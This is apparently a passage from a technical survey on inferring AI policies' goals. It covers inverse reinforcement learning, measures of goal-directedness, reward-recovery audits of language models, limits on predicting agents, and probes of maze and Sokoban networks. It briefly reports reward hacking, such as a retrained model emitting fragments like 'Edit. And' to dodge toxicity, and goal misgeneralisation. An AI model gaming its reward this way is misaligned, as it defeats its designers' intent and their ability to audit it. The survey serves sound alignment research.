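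Errors in the behavioural model can also distort the recovered reward. In the Boltzmann model, a wrong β only rescales the reward. If we need only the best policy and not the full ranking, the model also works for any agent that takes the best action most often. But a slightly wrong discount factor or model of the environment can make the recovered reward almost unrelated to the true one. The model that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any errors. Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in measuring the policy can cause large errors in the reward, though their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice.

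Although these are worst-case results, they can understate the ambiguity because they assume that the agent can reach every state in the training environment. It cannot reach the corridor state with the ball on square 1, so that state adds ambiguity beyond what the results cover.

### Changing the environment

An observer who can change the environment learns much more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. They prove that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant from behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which an observer can also recover it from several experts who share the same reward but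 act in different environments, even though one expert in one environment isn't enough.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes superficial ambiguity, which comes from how we write a reward down, from ambiguity that further experiments could remove. An observer who can choose any environment needs only about log(d/ε) of them to learn a reward over d states to within an error of ε. If ε is 0.001, going from a thousand states to a million raises the number of environments by only about 50%. In the corridor, moving the ball once is enough to separate the two candidates. Langosco and colleagues did the same kind of experiment when they made the wall in CoinRun permeable.

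However, these theorems assume that the agent pursues the same reward competently in every environment. A person can replan when facing a new road layout, but a frozen network only produces what its weights compute for the new input, which may not be good behaviour under any reward. If the corridor agent bumps into a wall when the ball moves, the experiment shows a lack of skill and may show nothing about a goal.

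### Does any goal fit well?

Before asking which reward explains a policy, we can ask whether any reward does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a policy by how much better a goal predicts its actions than random guessing does. For a given goal, they consider agents of every level of competence, each as random as that level allows, and keep the one that predicts the policy best. The score is

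average log-probability of the policy's actions under that agent − average log-probability under random guessing.

In one example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction also gives that choice a probability of 80%. The average log-probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because the method fits the level of competence separately. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because the measure doesn't distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it.

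When the goal is unknown, the method searches a family of goals for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world with a cliff. As they made the policy more random, its score fell towards zero for every goal in the family. In another test, they made the task easier by enlarging the target area. The score for the true goal fell, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target and a narrower goal described that better. So the goal that fits best may not be the one the agent was trained on.

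In the corridor, "reach the ball" and "reach square 5" get identical scores on the training behaviour. The scores also depend heavily on which variables the goal can be defined over. If the goal can be "take exactly these actions", any policy that never randomises gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues expect little insight from measuring a language model's goals over its own text. They add that a low score may only mean that nobody measured the right variable.

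*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) measures goal-directedness by generating policies in more and less goal-directed ways and comparing how likely each procedure is to produce the policy in question. An agent may fail because it lacks ability rather than a goal, so *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) first tests the agent's ability, then changes the environment in controlled ways to see whether its behaviour still fits the goal.

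*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because each one reports only how well a formal model fits a system. This is true by definition for as-if rewards, which are descriptions, but some descriptions are still better than others. "Reach the ball" and "reach square 5" make conflicting predictions when the ball moves off square 5, so at most one of them can be right.

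### Recovering rewards from language models

Some of these problems don't arise when a language model answers a single prompt. If we treat the whole answer as one action, there is no discount factor or model of the environment to get wrong. The usual approach is to compare answers from before and after training and look for a reward that would explain the change.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested reward recovery on two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained the models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a new reward by adding one layer to a frozen language model and training that layer to score non-toxic text above toxic text. Their loss function counts a pair ranked in the wrong order twice as heavily as one ranked correctly.

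They report up to 85% accuracy in predicting people's preferences. In the detailed results, the recovered rewards correctly classified 84% of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, slightly better than the original classifier. A perfect copy of the original would therefore have scored slightly lower, so this accuracy measures how well the recovered reward detects toxicity, not how closely it matches the reward used in training.

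Joselowitz and colleagues also found the ambiguity that the theory predicts. They saved the recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these rewards classified text about equally well, but some gave toxic sentences large penalties while others mainly gave non-toxic sentences large bonuses. The researchers consider this a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits a task or combine several.

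As a further test, the original models were trained again with the recovered rewards. On prompts likely to lead to toxic text, the small model had produced it 12.4% of the time before this training. The original reward reduced this to 6.7% and the recovered one to 6.2%, a difference within the margin of error. For the larger model, both rewards reduced the figure only slightly, from 23.7% to about 22%. When the original training had gone badly, the reward recovered from the small model was no better than chance, and training on it raised toxicity to 16.5%.

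*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible reward. It trains a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contains several answers from the earlier model. The score that does this best is the log-ratio that DPO uses as its implicit reward, plus a constant for each prompt. *IR³* learns this score in a separate network and needs only samples from the two models. In three experiments with known rewards, the recovered scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones. Models trained on the recovered scores won about half of their comparisons with the original trained models, as near-copies should.

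Beigi and colleagues concede that many rewards could explain the change in behaviour, but say they need only one. They split the recovered reward into features and look for those that encourage reward hacking, such as padding answers. To find these features, they need examples of answers that people already know to be hacked, because the recovered reward summarises what training did to the model without showing which parts were unwanted.

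A method can also return a clear answer because it allows only a few explanations. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, asked commercial and open language models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. They explained the choices with a model from psychology in which speakers weigh being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. The fitted weights shifted as expected when they instructed the language models to be informative or kind, and predicted new choices better than randomly chosen weights did. But the fit will always explain a language model's behaviour as a mix of those three aims, even if something else produced it.

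### The Alignment Auditor

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, ICLR 2026) estimates a distribution over rewards. Its method resembles the one Brown and colleagues used to audit Atari players, since each candidate reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Here the features are a language model's internal summary of a text. The weights are fitted with the formula that ordinary reward models use for people's preferences, but no person judges the pairs of answers. Instead, the method assumes that the trained model's answer usually has the higher reward, so the weights describe what changed in training.

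Bou and colleagues give all the weights the same broad normal distribution centred on zero. They divide the data into five parts and update the distribution five times, starting each round from the previous result. They measure the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution's volume shrinks.

With Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant was −196 after a single round and −897 after the sequential procedure. Accuracy at telling which of two answers came from the trained model barely changed, from 76.0% to 75.2%. The model's internal states contain 2,048 numbers, so the fall of 701 in the log-determinant, spread over that many weights, is equivalent to reducing each weight's variance by about 29%. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the data arrive in five parts or all at once, so the sequential result can be tighter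 only because it used more data or because of how the researchers approximated the calculation.

The distribution can also help detect unfamiliar text. The variance of the predicted reward had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. This is reassuring but not surprising. The variance of a weighted sum adds up the squared features, each multiplied by the variance of its weight, so it grows with distance almost automatically. A more demanding test added irrelevant keywords to some prompts. The variance separated the resulting answers from normal ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary toxicity classifier scored below 0.6.

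Bou and colleagues trained the original model on the average of the recovered rewards. The reward recovered after two or more rounds of updating reduced toxicity about as much as the true one. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking. The model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", and its final toxicity was also higher.

The method has been shown only under favourable conditions. The models had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, and each answer, about 20 tokens long, counted as a single choice. The reward had to be a weighted sum of fixed features, which Bou and colleagues acknowledge is restrictive for complex behaviour. Most importantly, they had trained the models on a known toxicity reward and could compare the recovered reward with it. They repeated the analysis with a known helpfulness reward and got an accuracy of about 73%. An auditor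 examining an unfamiliar model would have no known reward to compare against. If the model works over many steps, the problems with discounting and changed environments also apply.

### How a distribution can shrink around the wrong reward

A Bayesian distribution over rewards narrows with more data even if every reward it allows is wrong. Suppose a policy prefers answers of about 100 words, and an auditor considers only rewards proportional to length. If nearly all the answers in the data are shorter than 100 words, the evidence will favour "longer is better", and each new batch will make the auditor more confident. The distribution will then assign a very high reward to a 1,000-word answer, which the policy would avoid. Testing on more short answers would not expose the mistake. Bou and colleagues treat a widening distribution as a sign of conflict, but the distribution won't widen if every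 batch contains the same bias.

Approximations can also add false confidence. To keep the calculation manageable, Bou and colleagues treat the errors in different weights as independent. In the corridor, suppose the ball and square 5 each have a weight, with a variance of 1 before any data. The training behaviour shows only that the two weights add up to 1, say to within 0.1. Exact updating estimates the ball's weight at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.7, so it could easily be 0 or 1. The independent approximation gives the same estimate with a standard deviation of only 0.1. If the policy chases the ball, the true weight is 1, which is five of these smaller standard deviations from the estimate.

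The approximation goes wrong here because the ball and the square always appear together. Features inside a language model are often correlated too, so a falling log-determinant may partly measure this effect.

### Being pessimistic about a recovered reward

With a distribution over rewards, an engineer can again use the worst-case methods from earlier sections. The engineer can draw a thousand rewards from the distribution, score each answer under all of them, and use the 5th percentile of its scores as the answer's reward. These 5th-percentile scores can then be used to train a new policy or to choose among the old policy's answers.

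The candidate rewards first need a common scale and zero point, for the same reasons as the delivery robot's hypotheses. Of the two rewards that Joselowitz and colleagues recovered, one averaged 11 for non-toxic sentences and 1 for toxic ones, while the other averaged 7 and −19. Without a common scale and zero point, taking the lower score for each sentence would mostly mean using the second reward.

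Pessimism could protect the new policy from errors in the recovered reward. In Bou and colleagues' first round, the model found odd fragments whose average reward was too high. If those fragments were far from the training data, the variance of their reward would have been high, and a lower bound would have penalised them. Bou and colleagues retrained only on the average reward, so they didn't test this.

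But the distribution covers different explanations of what the old policy did. Suppose the delivery network learned from a reward that overlooked the lawn, and crossed it on every trip. The only alternative was a longer route along the pavement. An auditor finds two rewards that fit, one for short routes and one for grass. The pavement counts as zero under both, and the lawn as 1. A new alley then opens, which is as short as the lawn route but has no grass:

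| Route | If the network likes short routes | If it likes grass | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lawn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alley | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The worst-case rule picks the lawn, because crossing it is good under every explanation of why the network used to cross it. If the designers care about the grass, this is the worst of the three routes. The rule also rates the alley no better than the pavement, whereas the average ranked the alley second. More observations of the old network would not help, because no explanation of its behaviour would include a dislike of crossing lawns.

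The same calculation would protect the intended reward if the old policy had pursued it. If the network had learned from careful drivers who always kept off the grass, the rewards that fit its behaviour would include one that penalises driving on lawns, and the worst-case calculation would account for it. Bou and colleagues' retraining worked for a similar reason, because they had already succeeded in training the old policy to avoid toxicity, as they wanted. But an audit of a trained policy is usually meant to find out whether the policy pursues what its designers want. An auditor can use the candidate rewards to look for a mismatch, or to try to limit what the old policy might do in a new town, but must learn from the designers whether the grass matters.

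## How far does past behaviour bound a policy's choices in new conditions?

Knowing what a policy is trying to achieve may not be enough to predict its choices in new conditions, because they also depend on its beliefs about how the world works. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider every set of beliefs that fits an agent's past behaviour and identify the choices that all of those sets rule out. The previous section covered the reverse problem, where the environment was known and many as-if rewards fitted the behaviour.

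Bellot and colleagues describe the agent's beliefs as a causal model, which is a set of rules for how each variable depends on the others and on hidden factors. The model only has to account for the agent's behaviour, so the network need not contain anything like it. They assume that the observer knows the agent's utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and can see it in the data. They also assume that the agent always takes the option with the highest expected utility under its model, both in training and in the new conditions, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions in training are correct. They call this last condition grounding.

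The optimality assumption is strong for a frozen network, which may not adapt well to a change. The observer also needs outcomes for every option. A log of a finished policy that always makes the same choice lacks them, but records of its exploration during training might include them.

An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one option, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two options, the definitions coincide.

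### What the agent might expect

Suppose an intervention sets some variable to the value z, and the agent knows this. Let c be whatever else the agent observes before choosing. For each option d, the training data give three numbers: the probability p_d of seeing z when the agent takes d, the probability q_d of seeing c and z together, and the average utility m_d when both occur. The lowest and highest utilities that the agent could expect from d after the intervention are

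L(d) = m_d q_d / (q_d + 1 − p_d)

U(d) = (m_d q_d + 1 − p_d) / (q_d + 1 − p_d).

The main theorem says that the observer can rule out an option d* if and only if, for some other option d,

L(d) − U(d*) > 0.

In other words, d must be better than d* even if everything the data do not determine turns out badly for d and well for d*. If the agent observes nothing before choosing, both denominators equal 1. L(d) then counts every case in which the variable was not already z as a total failure, and U(d) counts it as a complete success.

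In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments to maximise the share of patients who recover. There are five equally common types of patient, and blood pressure is recorded as 0 or 1:

| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

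The types are hidden, so the data show only how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome follows each treatment. Overall, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI prefers treatment 1.

Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. In training, 40% of patients already had that reading. Among those patients, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. The data don't show how well either treatment would work for the other 60% if their reading changed to 1, so the AI might expect a success rate anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0, and from 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1.

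The worst-case advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and that of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the training data perfectly. Under one, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients taking the drug and treatment 0 works for 20%. Under the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so the AI would switch to treatment 0.

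More patients of the same kind would not help. When the agent observes nothing before choosing, the worst-case advantage can be positive only if the two options' values of p_d sum to more than 1. Here they sum to 0.8, so no pattern of outcomes could have ruled out a treatment. Suppose instead that 90% of patients had a reading of 1, and that treatment 1 worked for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 20%. The range would then be 0.72 to 0.82 for treatment 1 and 0.18 to 0.28 for treatment 0, so the observer could be sure the AI would choose treatment 1.

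The theorem is therefore most informative about conditions that were common in training. If a condition never occurred in training, every option's range runs from 0 to 1. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so even an observer who was certain that the agent wanted the coin could not have used this theorem to rule out the agent running past a coin placed elsewhere.

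### What narrows the bounds

Data from other environments can tighten the bounds if those environments include part of the change. For example, if the new conditions fix both blood pressure and diet, a trial that fixed only diet can help, provided the agent's beliefs are also correct in that trial.

Knowledge of causes can help even more. The medical bounds are wide because a hidden factor might affect both blood pressure and recovery. Patients whose reading is naturally 1 may then respond differently from the rest. If both the observer and the AI knew that no such factor existed, the AI would expect success rates of 100% and 50% and choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds also tighten under the weaker assumption that a recorded variable accounts for any such link.

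The bounds also depend on how precisely the observer can describe the change. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure will be different, the worst-case advantage is −1 for every pair of options, whatever the data. The observer can learn more from statistics from the new setting. Suppose the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have a reading of 1. For patients with that reading, the bounds are roughly −0.55 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and −1 for the reverse. Bellot and colleagues note that these bounds are not the tightest possible, so the AI may be more predictable than they suggest.

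Relaxing the assumptions widens the bounds. If the AI's beliefs about training may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the original bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 become about −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI notices only large differences in utility, an option must be worse by a clear margin before the observer can rule it out. The bounds also assume unlimited data, so an observer with a small sample would have to allow for sampling error.

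### Worst-case reasoning by an observer

The worst-case rule in the first section takes a minimum over rewards to choose a cautious policy, whereas here an observer takes a minimum over beliefs to predict a policy that may not be cautious. Ruling out a dangerous option is a safety guarantee, but the theorem compares options by the agent's utility, not the designers'. If the delivery network cares only about speed, and crossing the lawn is quicker under every model that fits its behaviour, the observer can rule out the pavement and reliably predict that the robot will damage the grass.

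The calculation treats the agent's goal as known. Uncertainty about the goal can only widen the bounds, because it adds combinations of goals and beliefs to the set and removes none. If the medical AI pursues its own idea of health instead of the recorded outcome, and the observer knows only that it counts at least 90% of recorded recoveries as healthy, the bounds fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's idea of health relates to the recorded outcome, both fall to −1. Even if the AI counts every recorded recovery as healthy, the first bound is −0.6, because the AI might also count as healthy some patients who were not recorded as recovered.

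This makes the result hard to apply to a policy whose goal nobody has established. An observer can't safely assume that the policy pursues its training reward, because that assumption is false when the goal has misgeneralised.

### The agent's own view of harm

Behaviour also doesn't determine how much harm the agent believes it causes. Bellot and colleagues define harm counterfactually: a treatment harms a patient who doesn't recover with it but would have recovered with the default treatment. Here the default is treatment 0. In one model that fits the success rates of 40% and 60%, everyone who recovers with treatment 0 would also recover with treatment 1, so treatment 1 harms nobody. In another, the two treatments help entirely different patients, so treatment 1 harms 40% of patients. The success rates can't distinguish these models because no patient receives both treatments.

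The paper's introduction says that an agent's perception of harm cannot be inferred from its behaviour alone. More precisely, behaviour limits it to a range, as a later theorem in the paper recognises. If s₀ and s₁ are the success rates of the default and the alternative, the definition implies that

max(0, s₀ − s₁) ≤ expected harm ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s₁),

which gives 0 to 0.4 here. The formula printed in the paper happens to give the same range in this case, but it can't be right in general. If both treatments cured everyone, it would put the expected harm at 1 instead of 0.

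An observer can infer even less from behaviour about perceived fairness, which Bellot and colleagues define by whether a person's expected outcome would change if they belonged to a different group. The possible values of this change always span a range of width 1 that includes zero, so an observer can never conclude that the agent believes its decisions are unfair.

### Agents that accept many goals

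An observer can learn much more about an agent that accepts goals as inputs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if such an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, an observer can infer how its environment works from its choices, without access to its internal activations.

Suppose a delivery robot of this kind knows that a gate opens 70% of the time when pushed. An experimenter asks it to turn left or right and then push the gate ten times. It succeeds if it turns left and the gate opens at most k times, or if it turns right and the gate opens more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the gate opens, so it should pick the more likely outcome. When k is 6, the probability of at most 6 openings is 35%, so it turns right. When k is 7, the probability of at most 7 openings is 62%, so it turns left. The experimenter can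 infer from this switch that the gate opens about seven times in ten.

The general guarantee is

error in P ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true probability of some transition, n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence, and δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101, and 0.02 when n is 1,001. An agent that is competent only at goals for the very next step may reveal nothing. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee empty, but Richens and colleagues still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

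This method works because the experimenter supplies the goal and can change it. A fixed end-to-end policy has no input for a goal, and its own goal is part of what the observer is trying to learn. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal and a world model, so recovering both from behaviour requires further assumptions. Instructions to a language model could serve as goals, but only where someone has established that the model pursues them competently.

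Even when the goal is known, an optimal policy for a single goal reveals little about its environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate that if every possible environment was equally likely beforehand, an optimal policy for one known reward reveals exactly n log₂ m bits about an environment with n states and m actions. For an environment the size of the one Richens and colleagues used, this is about 46 bits, while a full description requires 1,900 separate probabilities.

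A recovered world model might not settle the medical example either. Richens and colleagues point out that transition probabilities generally don't show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An agent can be competent at every goal in its usual environment without knowing the direction of causation, but it may need to know it when someone intervenes directly on blood pressure.

### Extensions in 2026

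Several papers have since weakened the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that randomise their choices and can't see the whole state. The agent must achieve more than half the best possible success rate, since otherwise it could toss a coin between the two options and reveal nothing. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only good average performance over the test goals. Nayebi also proves that even perfect transition probabilities don't generally determine what would have happened under a different action. Recovering the environment's dynamics would therefore not reveal the agent's view of harm.

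In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) start from a critic's values instead of a policy's choices, and look for the environment in which those values would be consistent with known rewards. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, exact values for one goal are enough to find it for almost any reward function. In a random environment, one goal is not enough in general. They trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to four positions, then extracted a world model from its critic. The critic's values were poor, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal at reaching target speeds, although the original agent had trained only on positions. An engineer who kept a policy's critic might use this method to check what the critic implies about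 the environment. However, the method doesn't apply to agents that never learned such values, and it requires the reward to be known.

An agent's competence is usually uneven, so *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests it one transition at a time. Where the agent passes, an observer can infer that transition's probability from its choices to within a small error, although the test requires an independent estimate of the true probability. Where the agent fails, the paper proves that one can construct a false model of the environment under which the same behaviour looks competent. An observer who sees only the behaviour therefore can't tell whether the agent has false beliefs or plans badly.

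## Do trained policies hold goals or values that can be read from their activations?

A network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, can provide evidence about its goals, beliefs and plans that behaviour alone does not. In small game-playing networks, researchers have found activation patterns that track a target or a plan, and editing these patterns changes the agent's moves. The evidence from language models is weaker, and some of it is not about goals.

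### Decoding, causal effect and completeness

The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

P(property) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If such a probe can tell from the delivery network's activations whether the camera shows grass, that property is decodable. This alone is unsurprising, since the grass is visible in the camera image. A careful experiment therefore trains a second probe on the raw image and compares the two.

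Being able to decode information from a network's activations also doesn't show that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later computation never uses. To test for a causal effect, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. They may set some activations to zero (ablation), replace them with activations from another input (patching), or add a chosen pattern to them (steering).

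A pattern can be decodable and causal but still be only part of the mechanism. Suppose erasing the delivery network's grass signal lowers the probability it gives the new route from 0.7 to 0.5, while replacing the real lawn with gravel lowers it to 0.2. Erasing the signal reproduces only two fifths of the effect of removing the grass, so the network must also respond to grass in some way that the researchers haven't found.

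*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that the first two tests can give opposite results in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from the objects' activations, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer. Patching them in the middle layers did change the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count there.

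*Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a common worry that a complex probe may infer features that the network doesn't use. A linear probe is less able to do this, but its success still doesn't prove that the network uses the feature.

### A maze network that sometimes wants cheese

Besides the CoinRun agent, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, investigated what determined where it went.

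Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some square. Predicting that the network would always go to the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time, with over a third fewer errors. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues.

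The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the network's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. Cheese just behind a wall could therefore attract the network even when the route to it was long, which looks more like a response to seeing something nearby than the pursuit of a single goal. A single goal could also produce predictable switching if it valued both places and discounted them by the length of the route, but an agent with that goal would care only about the number of steps.

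About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds to the layout of the maze. The researchers inspected these channels and found eleven with high values at the location of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these eleven channels with those from a different maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, but they must also carry some other information, because the move sometimes changed even when the position was the same.

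Editing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to another part of the maze. To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated the typical probability, per step, that the agent would head straight for the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. But at 0.695 per step, the agent would follow a ten-step route without a detour less than 3% of the time.

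Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any of the edits did, so although the eleven channels are decodable and causal, the network must have other ways of steering toward cheese that the researchers did not find.

### Plans inside Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban without an explicit model of the game, but performs several rounds of internal computation before each move.

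They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Each probe used only the square's 32 activations in one layer, and was far more accurate than probes that used the raw board.

Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent replaced some that turned out to be blocked. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans predicted its later actions more accurately.

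To test for a causal effect, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and a pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

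| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, so the 56% success rate for the box's route in the first layer is only modest evidence. The results for the third layer are much stronger evidence.

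In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the algorithm in a similar agent. They inspected all 96 of its channels and found that 59 hold parts of the plan. In a typical one, a high value at a square means a box there will move in a particular direction, such as left. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Doing this to a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

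The network's weights extend each path square by square from both ends. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. Knowing this, the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, which kept longer paths stable and let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

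Taufeeque and colleagues also compared direct edits to the channels with edits based on earlier researchers' probes. Editing the box channels made the agent take an alternative move chosen by the researchers 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the probes. For channels that represent the agent's own movement, direct edits worked 53.2% of the time and probes 20.7%. They explain that the probes had also put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict a plan well without showing exactly where the network stores it.

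The plan activations resemble a value function in some ways, since they spread positive and negative information along a path and determine which alternative the agent chooses. But they don't match the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step, because activations are no weaker for a longer path than for a short one. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects a box to a target first, and the researchers could use this to make it take the longer one. Someone searching the plan activations for the step penalty would therefore not find it, even though the agent behaves as if it were avoiding extra steps.

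Taufeeque and colleagues say their agent settles whether mesa-optimisers, trained systems that pursue a goal of their own through internal reasoning, exist. The evidence for internal planning is strong, and they found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starts. The evidence about the goal is less informative, because the agent trained on a single game and its learned values differed from the reward only in a harmless way. They also couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a network with a different design, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

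### Subgoals in networks that imitate

Language models first learn by predicting what people write, not by maximising a reward, so their activations may represent those people's goals. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) studied this in smaller networks, which they trained to predict the actions of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. Some experts moved through a grid, and others controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The training data contained no rewards or goal labels.

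In the grid world, a linear probe could still decode which location an expert was heading for, and it became more confident as the expert's movements provided more evidence. For the causal test, the researchers trained one small controller for each subgoal. It changes the activations e in one layer to

e + Ue,

where U is a matrix learned for that subgoal. With the right controllers switched on in the right order, the frozen network could complete longer sequences than it had seen in training, with the subgoals in new combinations.

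Probes and controllers worked best at different depths. Probes could decode the subgoal from the middle of the network to the end, but controllers were most effective in the middle, perhaps because later layers have already translated the subgoal into particular movements. An engineer who edited the layer where a probe is most accurate could therefore wrongly conclude that the subgoal had little effect.

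Kobayashi and colleagues describe the decoded quantity as a belief about an agent's goals. While the network is predicting an expert, the belief is about the expert's goals. It becomes something like the network's own goal only when the network's predictions are used as actions. The controllers also needed training, so they show that a small change is enough to produce goal-directed behaviour, but not that the network was already pursuing the goal.

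*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar pair of tests on a language model. It identifies 250 "goal heads" among the attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. The researchers replace some of these heads' states with states from a run in which the model had a different next step. They then check whether the readout changes to the new subgoal and whether the model's text pursues it. Another language model judges the text, and a mixture of the old and new subgoals doesn't count as a success. This test is stricter than decoding alone because the readout and the behaviour have to change together.

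### A language model looking for a square

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text, reasoned about it and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. Using the model's activations from before it began reasoning, probes predicted whether each square of the grid contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

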